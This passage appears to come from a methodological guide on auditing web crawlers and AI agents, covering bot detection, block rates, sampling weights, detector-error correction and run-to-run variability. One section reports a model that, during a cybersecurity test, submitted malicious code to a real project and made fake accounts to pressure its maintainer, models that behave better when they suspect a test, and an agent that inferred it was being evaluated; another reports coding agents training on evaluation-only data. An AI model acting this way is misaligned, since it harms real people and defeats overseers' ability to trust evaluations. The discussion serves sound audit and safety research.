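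Kochar and colleagues studied the controls that companies document and did not test whether they work. They also viewed everything from the United States and may have missed settings available only in other countries or after logging in. An auditor can test an advertising opt-out in the same way as a cookie banner, by changing only that control between two recorded sessions. For an agent, the auditor should also check the tools and other agents it calls. A browser can attach the user's refusal to every request it makes, but an agent may pass on the user's data without the refusal. Opt-outs from human review or model training are much harder to test, because the company carries out both on its own servers.

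## When websites block the auditor or show it different content

An auditor who tests an opt-out by comparing two recorded sessions assumes that the website treated both as it would treat a customer's. That assumption often fails because many sites use bot detection to tell automated visitors from people. They do this for ordinary reasons, such as stopping programs that try out stolen passwords, copy prices or click on advertisements. A site that takes a visitor for a bot may block it or show it different content from what other visitors see, which is called cloaking.

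Refusals are easy to detect because the server returns an error code, such as 403 for "forbidden" or 429 for "too many requests", or a challenge page with a puzzle to solve. The auditor can count these responses and report a block rate, the share of attempted visits that a website refuses or answers with a challenge.

When a website silently alters a page, it still returns a success status code. The page may look normal but lack advertisements, show a different price or not run its tracking scripts. If a booking site sends such a page to a restaurant-booking agent, the auditor will record a successful visit with few trackers and may wrongly credit the agent for the low count.

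### Ten thousand sites, four browser settings

In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) of the University of Bamberg measured how often sites visibly refuse automated browsers. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, they opened the homepages of the top 10,000 sites in Tranco, a ranking of popular websites that many researchers use. They visited each site four times, using Firefox and Chromium, each with a visible window and "headless", meaning without one. Crawlers often run headless because servers have no screen. All visits came from one data centre in Nuremberg, and the four visits to a site shared a network address.

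The researchers counted a visit as blocked if the server returned code 403, 429 or 503.

| Browser setting | Pages loaded | Visits blocked | Blocked share of all 10,000 | Blocked share of loaded and blocked visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, headless | 5,550 | 1,521 | 15.2% | 21.5% |
| Chromium, with window | 6,435 | 721 | 7.2% | 10.1% |
| Firefox, headless | 6,462 | 678 | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| Firefox, with window | 6,457 | 677 | 6.8% | 9.5% |

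The study reports the 15.2% and the roughly 7%. In each setting, more than 2,000 addresses failed for technical reasons, such as a domain name that did not resolve. The last column excludes these failures, along with timeouts and other error codes, so its figures are closer to the chance that a working site refuses the crawler.

Comparing the same sites in both modes isolates the effect of running headless. Of the 6,936 sites that answered both Chromium visits, 772 blocked only the headless browser and 14 blocked only the one with a window. For Firefox, the numbers were 15 and 12. The likely reason is that Chromium's headers, the lines of information sent with each request, identify the headless version by name, while Firefox's do not.

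To test this explanation, Gundelach and colleagues revisited 798 sites that had refused only headless Chromium, this time sending the same headers as ordinary Chromium. Of the 784 sites that responded, 590 (75%) delivered a page and 194 still refused. The researchers don't report visiting the sites with the original headers at the same time, so a few of the 590 might have delivered a page anyway. The sites that still refused probably relied on other signs of automation.

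Some error codes have causes other than bot detection. Of the 1,554 sites that blocked at least one setting, 919 returned a page that identified a bot-detection company, and another 353 blocked some settings but not others. The researchers attribute the blocking on these 1,272 sites (82%) to bot detection. The other 282 refused every browser they responded to, perhaps because of national restrictions or a faulty server. Some of them may instead refuse all visitors from data centres, which would make 82% too low.

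Many more sites check for bots than block them. On 46% of the 7,944 sites with usable recordings, scripts checked for properties that only automated browsers have. These sites could start blocking crawlers at any time. Some may already show crawlers different pages, which this study could not detect because it relied on error codes. It also covered only homepages and had no human visits for comparison.

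Most earlier studies report too little for readers to judge how much blocking affected the results. Gundelach and colleagues surveyed 81 papers from leading security, privacy and web-measurement conferences between 2020 and 2025 that used automated browsers to visit multiple websites. Of these, 83% did not discuss blocking and only 5% gave a block rate. Nearly half (47%) did not state whether the browser ran headless, although running Chromium headless roughly doubles the losses.

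### Losses concentrated at a few companies

Many websites reach their visitors through a content delivery network, a company that stores copies of pages on servers around the world. Some of these companies also sell bot detection, and Cloudflare turns it on by default for its free plans. In the Bamberg study, sites on Cloudflare blocked the crawler most often (788 of 2,128, or 37.0%), followed by sites on Akamai (110 of 417, or 26.4%). The rate was 16.3% for sites on Amazon's network and 5.1% for those on Google's. These rates count any site that blocked at least one of the four settings, so the comparable rate for all 10,000 sites is 15.5%, not the 7% for a single browser. Cloudflare served about 21% of all the sites but 51% of those that blocked. A site's popularity made almost no difference to whether it blocked the crawler.

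Losses concentrated in this way can bias a result even if the total loss is small. Suppose a tracker appears on half of the 400 sites that use a strict provider and on 20% of 600 other sites. Its true prevalence is 320 in 1,000, or 32%. If the crawler loses 148 sites at random, the expected estimate is still 32%. If the strict provider blocks 37% of its sites, the crawler also loses 148, but all from the group where the tracker is common. It then finds the tracker on 246 of the remaining 852 sites, or 28.9%. In general:

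error = share of sites lost × (prevalence among lost sites − prevalence among remaining sites)

Random loss makes the difference in brackets zero on average. If loss is related to the provider, the difference can persist however many sites the auditor adds, so a larger crawl may make the estimate more precise but leave it biased.

Gundelach and colleagues matched most of a million domains to network companies by looking up their addresses, without opening a page. Their claim that stratified sampling, in which researchers sample each group of sites separately, cannot solve this problem because a site's provider is unknown before the crawl therefore seems too pessimistic. An auditor could use the same lookup and give the remaining Cloudflare sites more weight. In the example above, this would restore the estimate to 32%, but only because the strict provider's blocked and unblocked sites had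 the tracker equally often. If a provider's shops block crawlers and its blogs do not, reweighting by provider will not correct for the missing shops.

A refusal can also add false data. Cloudflare's detection scripts collect many browser traits, so a crawler that mistakes a challenge page for the real page may report that the site fingerprints its visitors. Of the 110 blocking sites that used Akamai, 103 returned error pages with no sign of a bot-detection company, so a researcher could easily mistake the blocks for server failures.

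### Pages that load but behave differently

Research on altered pages goes back further, and its early results conflict. *Analysing and strengthening OpenWPM's reliability* (Krumnow, Jonker and Karsch, 2022) describes two comparisons. In one, OpenWPM, the crawler used in the million-site census, encountered three times as many tracking domains as people did. In the other, an automated Firefox received 84% less third-party traffic than a Firefox without the usual automation software.

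Krumnow and colleagues found that a website could detect OpenWPM in every mode they tested. They crawled 100,000 popular sites and found scripts that could detect it on about 14% of front pages, or 19% of sites when they also visited up to three inner pages. Most of these scripts checked for automated browsers in general, but scripts on 356 sites checked for OpenWPM specifically.

To test whether sites changed their pages when they detected a crawler, researchers sent a plain and a disguised version of OpenWPM to 1,417 sites with detection scripts, at nearly the same time and from two home connections. Advertising and tracking made up almost the same share of traffic for both. The disguised version received 46% more audio and video files, but 16% fewer cookies and 57% fewer cookies suitable for tracking. A plain crawler would therefore have overstated cookie tracking on these sites, the opposite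 of what one might expect.

Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Realistic and Reproducible Web Crawl Measurements*, varied the network as well as the browser. They visited 25,000 sites from a home connection, a university and Amazon's cloud, using a plain headless browser and a disguised one with a window. They visited each site with all six combinations at once, in three separate rounds. Only 72 sites refused every visit from the cloud and none from the other networks, and only 11 refused every visit from the home connection and none from the others.

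Differences among pages that loaded were more common. On the home connection, about 19% of advertising and tracking domains received clearly different numbers of requests from the two browsers. The disguised browser sent more requests to 9.8% of domains and the plain browser sent more to 8.9%, although one passage in the paper describes these as domains that the plain browser missed. The network mattered less. With the disguised browser, 5.4% of advertising and tracking domains received more requests from the home connection and 2.9% received more from the cloud.

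Both experiments used a disguised crawler in place of a person. In *Beyond the Crawl*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic (2025) recruited 30 people to visit 3,000 sites with their own browsers, then sent a crawler to the 14,895 pages those people had visited. The people encountered fingerprinting on 471 sites, and the crawler missed it on 211 of them (45%).

| Where the crawler missed the fingerprinting | Sites |
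|---|---|
| The visit failed | 15 |
| Login or account page | 15 |
| Inner content page | 46 |
| Homepage that loaded successfully | 135 |

A block rate would have counted only the 15 failed visits, or 7% of the missed sites. The researchers opened 11 of the 135 homepages by hand to find out why the crawler had missed them. Five ran bot detection after the page had loaded, and four waited for the visitor to accept cookies, which the crawler never did. The researchers could not explain the other two. If the same proportions held for all 135, bot detection would account for about 61, but 11 pages are too few for a reliable estimate. The participants' browser extension also missed some fingerprinting because of a fault, so the crawler's true rate of missed sites may differ from 45%.

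### Three explanations for a blocked agent

Researchers who use a crawler to measure what people see online count any special treatment of the crawler as an error. In an audit of an agent, some of that treatment is part of the result, because the agent is itself a program and its users will also run into sites that block it. Suppose an agent is booking a trip and the booking stops at the payment page. The site may block this agent for every customer, or it may have reacted to the laboratory's network or to a day-old account. The agent may also have stopped on its own because its provider or model detected the audit.

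If the site refuses this agent for everyone, the refusal is real behaviour and belongs in the results. This is the most plausible explanation for a refusal when the agent runs in the provider's cloud, because its traffic usually comes from the same kinds of network whoever gives the instruction. There is little evidence on how often sites refuse an agent for everyone. In the *FP-Agent* experiment, Cloudflare's free controls fully recognised only one of seven agents. The Bamberg figures come from automated browsers without a language model, and the 15.2% is probably too high for agents that work in a user's ordinary Chrome, which does not identify itself as headless.

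A site can also let the agent in but show it a different page. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, showed on a small test site that a server can send one page to people and another to AI agents, and called for large-scale measurement of how often sites do this. If a live site did this to every user's agent, it would be a finding about the web that agents encounter, but an auditor who checked the page only in her own browser would miss it.

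Some refusals are artefacts of the auditor's test setup. The 72 sites that turned away only Amazon's network show that this happens, though they made up 0.3% of the sites in that study. An agent that runs on the user's machine will usually browse from a home or an office, so an auditor who installs it on a rented server may record refusals that few users would see. The auditor should treat these runs as missing data and calculate how much they could change the final estimate.

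Evidence about new accounts is weaker because none of the crawling studies above varied account age. A shop might demand extra checks from an account with no purchases. The participants in *Beyond the Crawl* used their own devices, while the crawler had no personal history, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

### When the provider or the model recognises the audit

An agent's provider knows an account's e-mail address, its payment card and the network it connects from, so it could recognise a research group and apply stricter settings to the group's account. None of the audits described so far reports this, but an auditor who uses only research accounts has no ordinary accounts to compare them with.

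The evidence that models suspect tests is much better. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity test with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to attack a simulated network, but it also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

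In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's reasoning and replayed the situation with simulated tools. Mythos 5 had often written that the maintainer was simulated, but for poor reasons. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. So when a model writes "this is a test", that doesn't necessarily mean it has recognised a test.

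Newer models raised the opposite difficulty, since they may recognize that they are being tested. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models in the replay, and the researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that the replay might be a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

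Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model writes that it is in a simulation, because some models write this in real use too. Good behaviour deserves less trust when the model suspects a test. If an agent notes that a shoe shop looks like an experiment and then withholds the user's phone number, it might still give the number to a real shop.

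The advice about bad behaviour is sound as a warning but less reliable for estimating how often such behaviour occurs. An agent that believes a page is fake may enter personal data carelessly because it expects no harm, much as Mythos 5 used the supposed simulation to justify its attack. The plain *AgentTell* pages could conceivably have had this effect.

Asking the agent whether it thinks the situation is real does not settle the matter. Mythos 5 resumed its task from a summary of earlier work, to which the researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With more evidence, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions.

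Clues that reveal a test are hard to remove. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers put OpenClaw in an isolated environment and told it to find out where it was. The agent identified the institute from network settings and certificates, worked out an employee's full name and inferred that it was in an evaluation. The researchers hid more details after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other routes to them. The researchers add that a lack of detail can also lead an agent to suspect a test. Because OpenClaw was told to investigate, the experiment doesn't measure how often a shopping agent would look for such clues.

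The AISI researchers could also read the models' full reasoning. Outsiders usually receive only a summary of a commercial agent's reasoning, or none at all, so they cannot assume the agent did not suspect a test just because it never mentioned one. They can run the same task on a bare test page and on a realistic one with ordinary text, images and a plausible address. If the agent discloses much less on one page than on the other, the disclosure rate from either page alone is a poor guide to how it behaves for customers.

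### Paired checks

An auditor can separate most of these explanations with paired visits, in which she changes one condition and starts both visits at the same time. For an agent that runs on the user's machine, the obvious pair is a home connection and a data centre. Suppose she gives the agent the same booking task on 100 sites from both networks:

| Result | Sites |
|---|---|
| Both visits succeed | 80 |
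| The site refuses both | 6 |
| The site refuses only the data centre | 12 |
| The site refuses only the home connection | 2 |

Only the 14 sites with different results help show whether the network matters. If it did not, each of them would be equally likely to refuse either visit, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. The network therefore probably matters, and most of the 12 refusals were probably caused by the auditor's network and would not happen to an agent that people use at home.

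As in a traffic audit, the auditor also needs some pairs of visits under identical conditions. Jueckstock and colleagues counted a site as refusing a network only if visits from that network failed in every round and visits from the other networks never failed. Simultaneous visits can also interfere with each other. In that study, 30 sites refused only the disguised browser, possibly because its request usually arrived just after another from the same address and triggered a limit on repeated visits.

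For the six sites that refused both visits, a person should open the same page from the same home connection in an ordinary browser. If that visit works, the site is probably blocking the agent or its browser. If it also fails, the cause may be a national restriction or a fault. A human visit is also the main check for cloud agents, because the auditor cannot choose which network their browsers connect from.

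When a page loads, the auditor can compare its price, form fields, cookie banner and the third parties in its traffic with those from a human visit. Advertisements and prices can also differ between two people, so a second human visit helps measure this ordinary variation.

Screenshots help identify challenge pages that arrive with a success code and error pages that look like server faults. Gundelach and colleagues used screenshots and the returned pages to verify each block they attributed to a named company. But a screenshot cannot show that a tracking script never started. The 135 homepages on which the crawler missed fingerprinting may well have looked normal, so the auditor has to keep the network recordings too.

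Comparing new accounts with older ones can reveal whether a website treats new accounts differently, but older accounts also have a history, and a shop may change its offers because of past purchases rather than suspicion. It is better to create several accounts for the same invented user at different times and use them as little as possible before the test. To check whether the provider recognises researchers, the auditor could ask volunteers to run some of the tasks on their ordinary accounts, with marker values in place of their own data.

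The published report should include the block rate, whatever the checks find. Gundelach and colleagues recommend stating the browser, its version and whether it ran with a visible window, the rate of blocks or failures, the hosting providers in the sample, and any disguise used. For agents, the auditor should also distinguish runs the site refused from runs the agent abandoned. If an agent meets a puzzle on the site and gives up, a log that contains only "task failed" doesn't show that the site contributed to the failure.

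### Should the auditor disguise the browser?

Some researchers modify a crawler so that websites take it for a person's browser. They argue mainly that this makes measurements more accurate. A study of tracking should describe what people encounter, and sites may show something different to a crawler they treat as a bot. The 57% difference in tracking cookies between the plain and the disguised OpenWPM is a strong example. For this reason, Jueckstock and colleagues advise against using a standard headless browser to assess privacy and security.

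The objection to disguising an automated browser is that it deceives sites that have refused automated visitors, often for good reasons. Tools made for research can also help people who copy content or commit fraud. Krumnow and colleagues, who published their disguised browser, reply that it offers little to such people. An attacker who targets one site does not need a tool built for visiting thousands, and large-scale fraud needs more than an ordinary-looking browser to get past current defences. Sites can still limit repeated visits from the same source. This reply is reasonable for their tool, but it does not answer the objection about deception.

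Disguise is also unreliable. The crawler in *Beyond the Crawl* used a disguise and still missed fingerprinting on 45% of the sites where people encountered it. A disguise that works now may fail within a year, which makes the study harder to repeat.

Crawlers can get much of the benefit without deception. In the Bamberg study, running Chromium with a window lowered the block rate from 15.2% to 7.2%, and the browser still sent its true name. A researcher can then have people visit a random sample of the sites that still block the crawler, or ask the sites' owners for permission.

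Disguising the browser is hardest to justify when the audit is of the agent itself. If a booking site blocks the agent, an auditor who disguises the agent's browser will record bookings and data flows that customers using the agent could not have produced. She should leave the browser as the provider ships it and record the block as a result.

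## From a sample of runs to an estimate for the ecosystem

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of the 10,000 tools in a registry send users' phone numbers to outside companies, and that 500 of those tools account for 80% of all use. She cannot run them all, so she draws random samples of 200 from the 500 heavily used tools and 200 from the other 9,500. She gives each sampled tool a marker phone number, and a detector program searches the recorded traffic for it. The detector flags 60 of the heavily used tools (30%) and 20 of the others (10%).

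### Three rates from one sample

These results support three different percentages.

| Rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, pooled | (60 + 20) ÷ 400 | What share of the 400 tested tools did the detector flag? |
| 11%, per tool | 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10% | What share of the tools in the registry would it flag? |
| 26%, by use | 0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 10% | What share of all use goes to tools it would flag? |

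The pooled rate depends on how the auditor divided her sample, so it is not an estimate of the rate for the registry. If she had tested 40 heavily used tools and 360 others, and each group's rate had stayed the same, the pooled rate would have been 12%.

The 11% would help a registry operator plan a review, since it implies about 1,100 flagged tools. The 26% is closer to what users face, but it is not the share of uses in which a phone number leaks, because a flagged tool may leak only occasionally. It also assumes that, within each group, flagged tools get as much use as the rest. If ten tools received half of all use, a random 200 of the top 500 would include only about four of them. The auditor should then test all ten and sample the others. She also has to give the source of her usage figures.

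Weighting by use makes a large difference in real data too. Zeber, Bird and colleagues recorded the browsing of about 52,000 Firefox users for *The Representativeness of Automated Web Crawls as a Surrogate for Human Browsing* (2020). The median popular site contacted 4.5 third-party domains per visit, but the median fell to 2.9 when they weighted sites by number of visits.

### How far chance could move the result

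Another random draw of 400 tools would have given somewhat different rates. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For the rate per tool, the auditor takes each group's weight squared, multiplies it by the group's rate and by one minus that rate, and divides by the number of tools tested. The square root of the sum is the standard error:

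√(0.05² × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.95² × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) = 0.020

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 7.0% to 15.0%. The same calculation with weights of 0.80 and 0.20 gives 20.9% to 31.1% for the rate by use. This interval is slightly too wide because the auditor tested 200 of the 500 heavily used tools, which reduces the sampling error. Adjusting for this narrows it to about 22% to 30%.

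Nearly all the uncertainty in the 11% comes from the 9,500 less popular tools. If the auditor sampled 20 heavily used tools and 380 others, the margin for the 11% would shrink from 4 percentage points to 3, but the margin for the rate by use would grow to 16. She therefore has to decide which rate she needs before she draws the sample.

This simple method is unreliable for rare behaviour. If the detector flagged none of the 400 tools, the interval would have zero width, as if the auditor had proved that no tool leaks. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) cites simulations in which simple 95% intervals contained the true value less than 85% of the time when prevalence was below 2%. The paper develops a method for medical surveys that handles low rates, weighted groups and an imperfect test together, and this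 method would suit an audit of tools equally well.

### Correcting for the detector's errors

A detector's sensitivity is the share of leaking tools that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean tools that it leaves unflagged. Suppose they are 0.80 and 0.95. The auditor can then correct the 11% with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

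true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.11 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.75 = 0.08

(The correction for agent visits in a server log was the same formula, with the false-alarm rate in place of specificity.)

Working forwards from 8% confirms the result. If 800 of the 10,000 tools leak, the detector flags 640 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,200 clean tools, or 460, which brings the total to 1,100 flags, or 11% of all tools. About 42% of the flags are wrong. A correction for precision alone, like the one Kraishan used for the MCP registry, would remove the 460 false alarms and give 6.4%, but it would leave out the 160 leaking tools that the detector missed.

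The same detector underestimates the rate by use, which the formula corrects from 26% to 28%. With these error rates, false alarms and misses cancel out when the observed rate is 20%. The correction lowers observed rates below that level and raises those above it.

Low rates are very sensitive to specificity. With a specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate per tool would be 10.4%, and with 0.90 it would be 1.4%. Below 0.89 it would be negative, because the detector would then flag more than 11% of tools on average even if none leaked. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists this among the formula's limitations. Bayer and colleagues replace negative results with zero, which is reasonable as long as the auditor also publishes the uncorrected rate.

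The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from tools whose behaviour she already knows, which adds uncertainty. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) splits the variance of the corrected rate into contributions from the main sample, the sensitivity test and the specificity test. If the auditor tested her detector on 100 leaking tools and 100 clean ones, the interval around 8% would run from about 0.5% to 15.5%, and the specificity test would contribute almost half of the variance. If she tested 1,000 clean tools instead of 100, the interval would narrow to between 2.4% and 13.6% with the same main sample.

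*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reanalyses a survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara, California, that had this problem. The uncorrected prevalence was 1.5%, with an interval of 1.11% to 1.97%. But the test's specificity was estimated from only 371 samples, and all but one of the methods that allowed for the test's errors gave an interval that included zero.

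Liu and colleagues applied the formula to agent skills. This raised the estimated share of vulnerable skills only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. Their interval of 23% to 30% looks too narrow. They tested their scanner on 63 vulnerable and 137 harmless skills, and the standard calculation with those numbers gives about 21.5% to 31.5%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 test skills, because the main sample of 31,132 skills is so large.

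The formula also assumes that the detector performs equally well on all tools. Popular tools may have more complicated traffic and cause more false alarms. If specificity were 0.85 for popular tools and 0.95 for the others, the corrected rate by use would be 20% instead of 28%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to correct a language model's judgments on 65,704 pairs of review comments and acknowledges the same assumption. An auditor can test it by labelling tools from both groups and estimating each group's error rates separately, although each estimate will rest on fewer cases.

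### Tools that would not run

Even if the detector made no errors, the uncorrected 11% might describe only the 85% of tools that the auditor could run, because the other 15% crashed, required an account she could not get, or refused her connection. The rate for the whole registry would then be between 9.35% (0.85 × 11%), if none of those other tools leak, and 24.35% (9.35% + 15%), if all of them do.

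As with the deleted skills in the marketplace scan, the true rate must lie between these bounds, apart from sampling error. If the interval of 7% to 15% applies to the tools that ran, the full range is about 6% to 28%. Testing more tools that run would not narrow this range much, because the 15-point gap between the bounds comes entirely from tools that don't run.

It is better to get some of the missing tools working. Suppose the auditor picks 40 of them at random, spends a day on each, and finds that 10 leak. Her best estimate then becomes 9.35% + 0.15 × 25%, or 13.1%. She may also find that some of them no longer run for anybody. These tools expose no users, so she could reasonably remove them from the population, provided she reports how many she removed.

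Losses accumulate when an auditor compares several settings and keeps only the cases that succeed in all of them. Demir, Hörnemann and colleagues (2023), in *On the Similarity of Web Measurements Under Different Experimental Setups*, visited the same web pages with five browser setups. Each setup failed on about 11% of pages, but only 55% of pages loaded in all five, close to the 56% (0.89⁵) expected if failures were independent. Another passage in the paper gives the share of pages dropped as 34%, which would leave 66%. An auditor who compares five countries could lose nearly half of her tools in the same way, and the remaining tools might be unusually reliable.

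### Leaks that appear in only some runs

So far we have treated each tool as either leaking or not, but an agent can leak in one run and not in the next. If it leaks in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no leaks in 20 independent runs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The auditor would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak.

Finding no leaks in 30 runs does not rule out a leak rate near 10%. An agent that leaks in 9.5% of runs would still have a 5% chance of producing that result (0.905³⁰). As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate after a series of runs with no leaks is three divided by the number of runs.

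*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) documents a real case of rare misbehaviour. Six combinations of coding agent and model were each run 52 times on the same task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. In 10 of the 312 runs (3.2%), the delivered program broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation. At that rate, a team with three runs would see no violation 91% of the time. The ten runs included the seven highest scores, so a team that kept only its best result would probably pick the rule-breaking program if it had one.

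The same experiment shows that agents are hard to rank from a few runs. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that distinguishing the agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. If an auditor ranks one agent as more private than another after three runs, the result is probably due in large part to chance.

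Totals over many tasks are much steadier than results on a single task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 tasks. An agent's total score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten repeats, even with the model's temperature, the setting that controls random variation in its output, at zero. Outsiders usually can't change this setting in a commercial agent. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found less movement, with a standard deviation of about one point over three repeats for each of two models.

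Scores on individual tasks can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the model Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) explains that two runs can have almost the same total while disagreeing on many of the tasks. The hypothetical auditor can therefore trust her rate for the registry more than her verdict on any particular tool. She should run a company's tool many more times before naming the company.

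The number of runs also affects what counts as a leaking tool. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If these had been leaks, any of the three figures would have been a defensible rate to report. For privacy, the "at least once" rate is usually the most relevant, but it rises with every added run. A tool that leaks in 15% of runs has an 80% chance of leaking at least once in ten. The auditor's sensitivity of 0.80 could therefore reflect too few runs, even if her program found every marker in the traffic.

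Repeated runs of one tool also contain less information than runs of different tools. Suppose the auditor runs each of the 400 tools ten times, and the results of any two runs of the same tool have a correlation of 0.5. Her 4,000 runs contain about as much information as 4,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 727, independent runs. An interval that treats all 4,000 as independent would be far too narrow. She can avoid this with a bootstrap, which draws 400 tools from her results at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all ten runs of each, and recalculates the rate. It repeats this process thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used this method with scientific papers in place of tools, and also varied the language model's sensitivity and specificity in each round.

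If a language model judges the results, its verdicts vary as well. Liu and colleagues ran their classifier twice on 200 skills, and 11 verdicts changed. When they reworded its prompt, 18 changed. Auditors can separate the judge's variation from the agent's by scoring the same recorded runs several times.

### Prompts and users are samples too

Every run also needs a prompt, a user, a language, a country and a subscription, and each choice can change the rate. In the shopping experiments by Roh and colleagues, agents overshared most on Amazon when the user's background came as e-mails rather than as a chat or a plain description. An audit that used only one prompt style would have reported a different level of oversharing for the same agents.

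The choice of invented users also affects the estimate. The 61.1% leak rate in *AgentTell* is an average over 20 kinds of secret. Agents leaked personal attributes and account settings most often, and the names of services where the user had an account least often. If the experiment had included more secrets of the last kind, the same agent behaviour would have produced a lower average. Nobody knows how often agents handle each kind in real use, so the average does not estimate the leak rate among real users.

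For some prompts, whether a model complies is nearly random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four small models on 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. The decision to comply varied across these combinations for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Two auditors could therefore get different results from many of the same prompts.

Studies often exclude some languages. Liu and colleagues removed skills that were not in English, so their 26.1% applies only to English-language skills. Country also affects tracking. Demir, Große-Kampmann and colleagues, in *Reproducibility and Replicability of Web Measurement Studies*, found an average of 6.9 trackers per page from the United States, 5.6 from Japan and 4.5 from the European Union. There is less evidence on subscriptions. The IMDEA audit of chatbots found no clear difference between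 free and paid accounts, but the auditor should not assume the same is true of agents, because a paid tier can come with a different model or default settings.

Testing every combination of 30 prompts, five users, four languages, six countries and three tiers would take 10,800 runs per tool, or 4.32 million for 400 tools, which is too many to be feasible. The auditor can instead assign ten random combinations to each tool. She will learn little about how one tool behaves in French, but she will have about 1,000 runs in each language across all tools, enough to detect a large difference between languages.

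Random assignment does not make the prompts representative of what users ask. The auditor wrote the 30 prompts herself, and she has no public record of users' requests to sample from. Her confidence interval accounts for random variation in which tools were drawn, but not for differences between her prompts and users' requests. She could have a second person independently write another 30 prompts and report the rate for each set.

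### What happened when web researchers repeated their measurements

Zeber and colleagues first tested repeatability by running 15 identical crawlers on one server at the same time and sending them to the 1,000 most popular sites. The number of third parties per site barely changed between crawlers, but two crawlers typically shared only about 90% of the third-party domains and 81% of the full addresses.

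They then compared a crawl of about 100,000 pages with their volunteers' browsing in the summer of 2019. On the same list of popular sites, the median number of third-party domains contacted per visit was 11.6 for the crawler and 4.5 for people. For known trackers, the median was 6.1 for the crawler and 1.9 for people.

One likely reason is that the crawler arrived at each site with an empty browser. Advertising companies match their cookies with one another when they encounter a new visitor, but don't need to repeat this for someone they already know. Firefox was also starting to block some tracking cookies at the time, and the researchers could not establish how much each cause contributed. An agent that opens a fresh browser for every task may trigger the same extra traffic, so results from fresh profiles may overstate tracking for people whose agent works in their everyday browser.

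When a volunteer returned to a site the next day, the third parties on the two visits overlapped by only 40% on average. People may therefore encounter many more companies over several weeks than on any single visit, even if the number per visit is low.

A crawler can contact too many companies overall and still miss particular scripts, so these results need not conflict with those of Annamalai and colleagues, whose crawler missed fingerprinting on 45% of the sites where people encountered it. Zeber and colleagues found fingerprinting on about 12% of popular sites in both the crawl and the human data, but for most types of fingerprinting, only 30% to 40% of the domains supplying the scripts appeared in both. Two audits can therefore produce the same prevalence estimate but different lists of companies.

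The five-setup experiment by Demir and colleagues included a duplicate of the reference setup, which was essential for interpreting the other results. 52% of page elements appeared in all five setups, and 24% appeared in only one. The setup with an old browser version and the one without a window each differed from the reference setup about as much as the duplicate did, so neither change had a visible effect. Simulated key presses did matter, since the reference setup loaded 34% more elements than the setup without them.

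Some measures are also more repeatable than others. In the study of 24 setups by Demir and colleagues, the number of tracking requests varied by up to 27% over twelve days, while the number of tracking domains varied by only 3.5%. An auditor will probably get more stable results by counting the companies that receive a marker than by counting requests.

Many published studies leave out information another team would need to repeat them. Demir and colleagues reviewed 117 web-measurement papers from 2016 to 2021 against 18 criteria. The papers satisfied 41.9% of the criteria and gave no information on half of them. About 73% of the papers did not list all the pages they analysed, 72% did not state the crawl's location, and 63% did not repeat the measurement. Only 24% made their results openly available.

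### A checklist for repeating an audit

Most of those 18 criteria also apply to agents, but agents require some additions, such as prompts and the number of runs. To let another team repeat her work, an auditor should publish:

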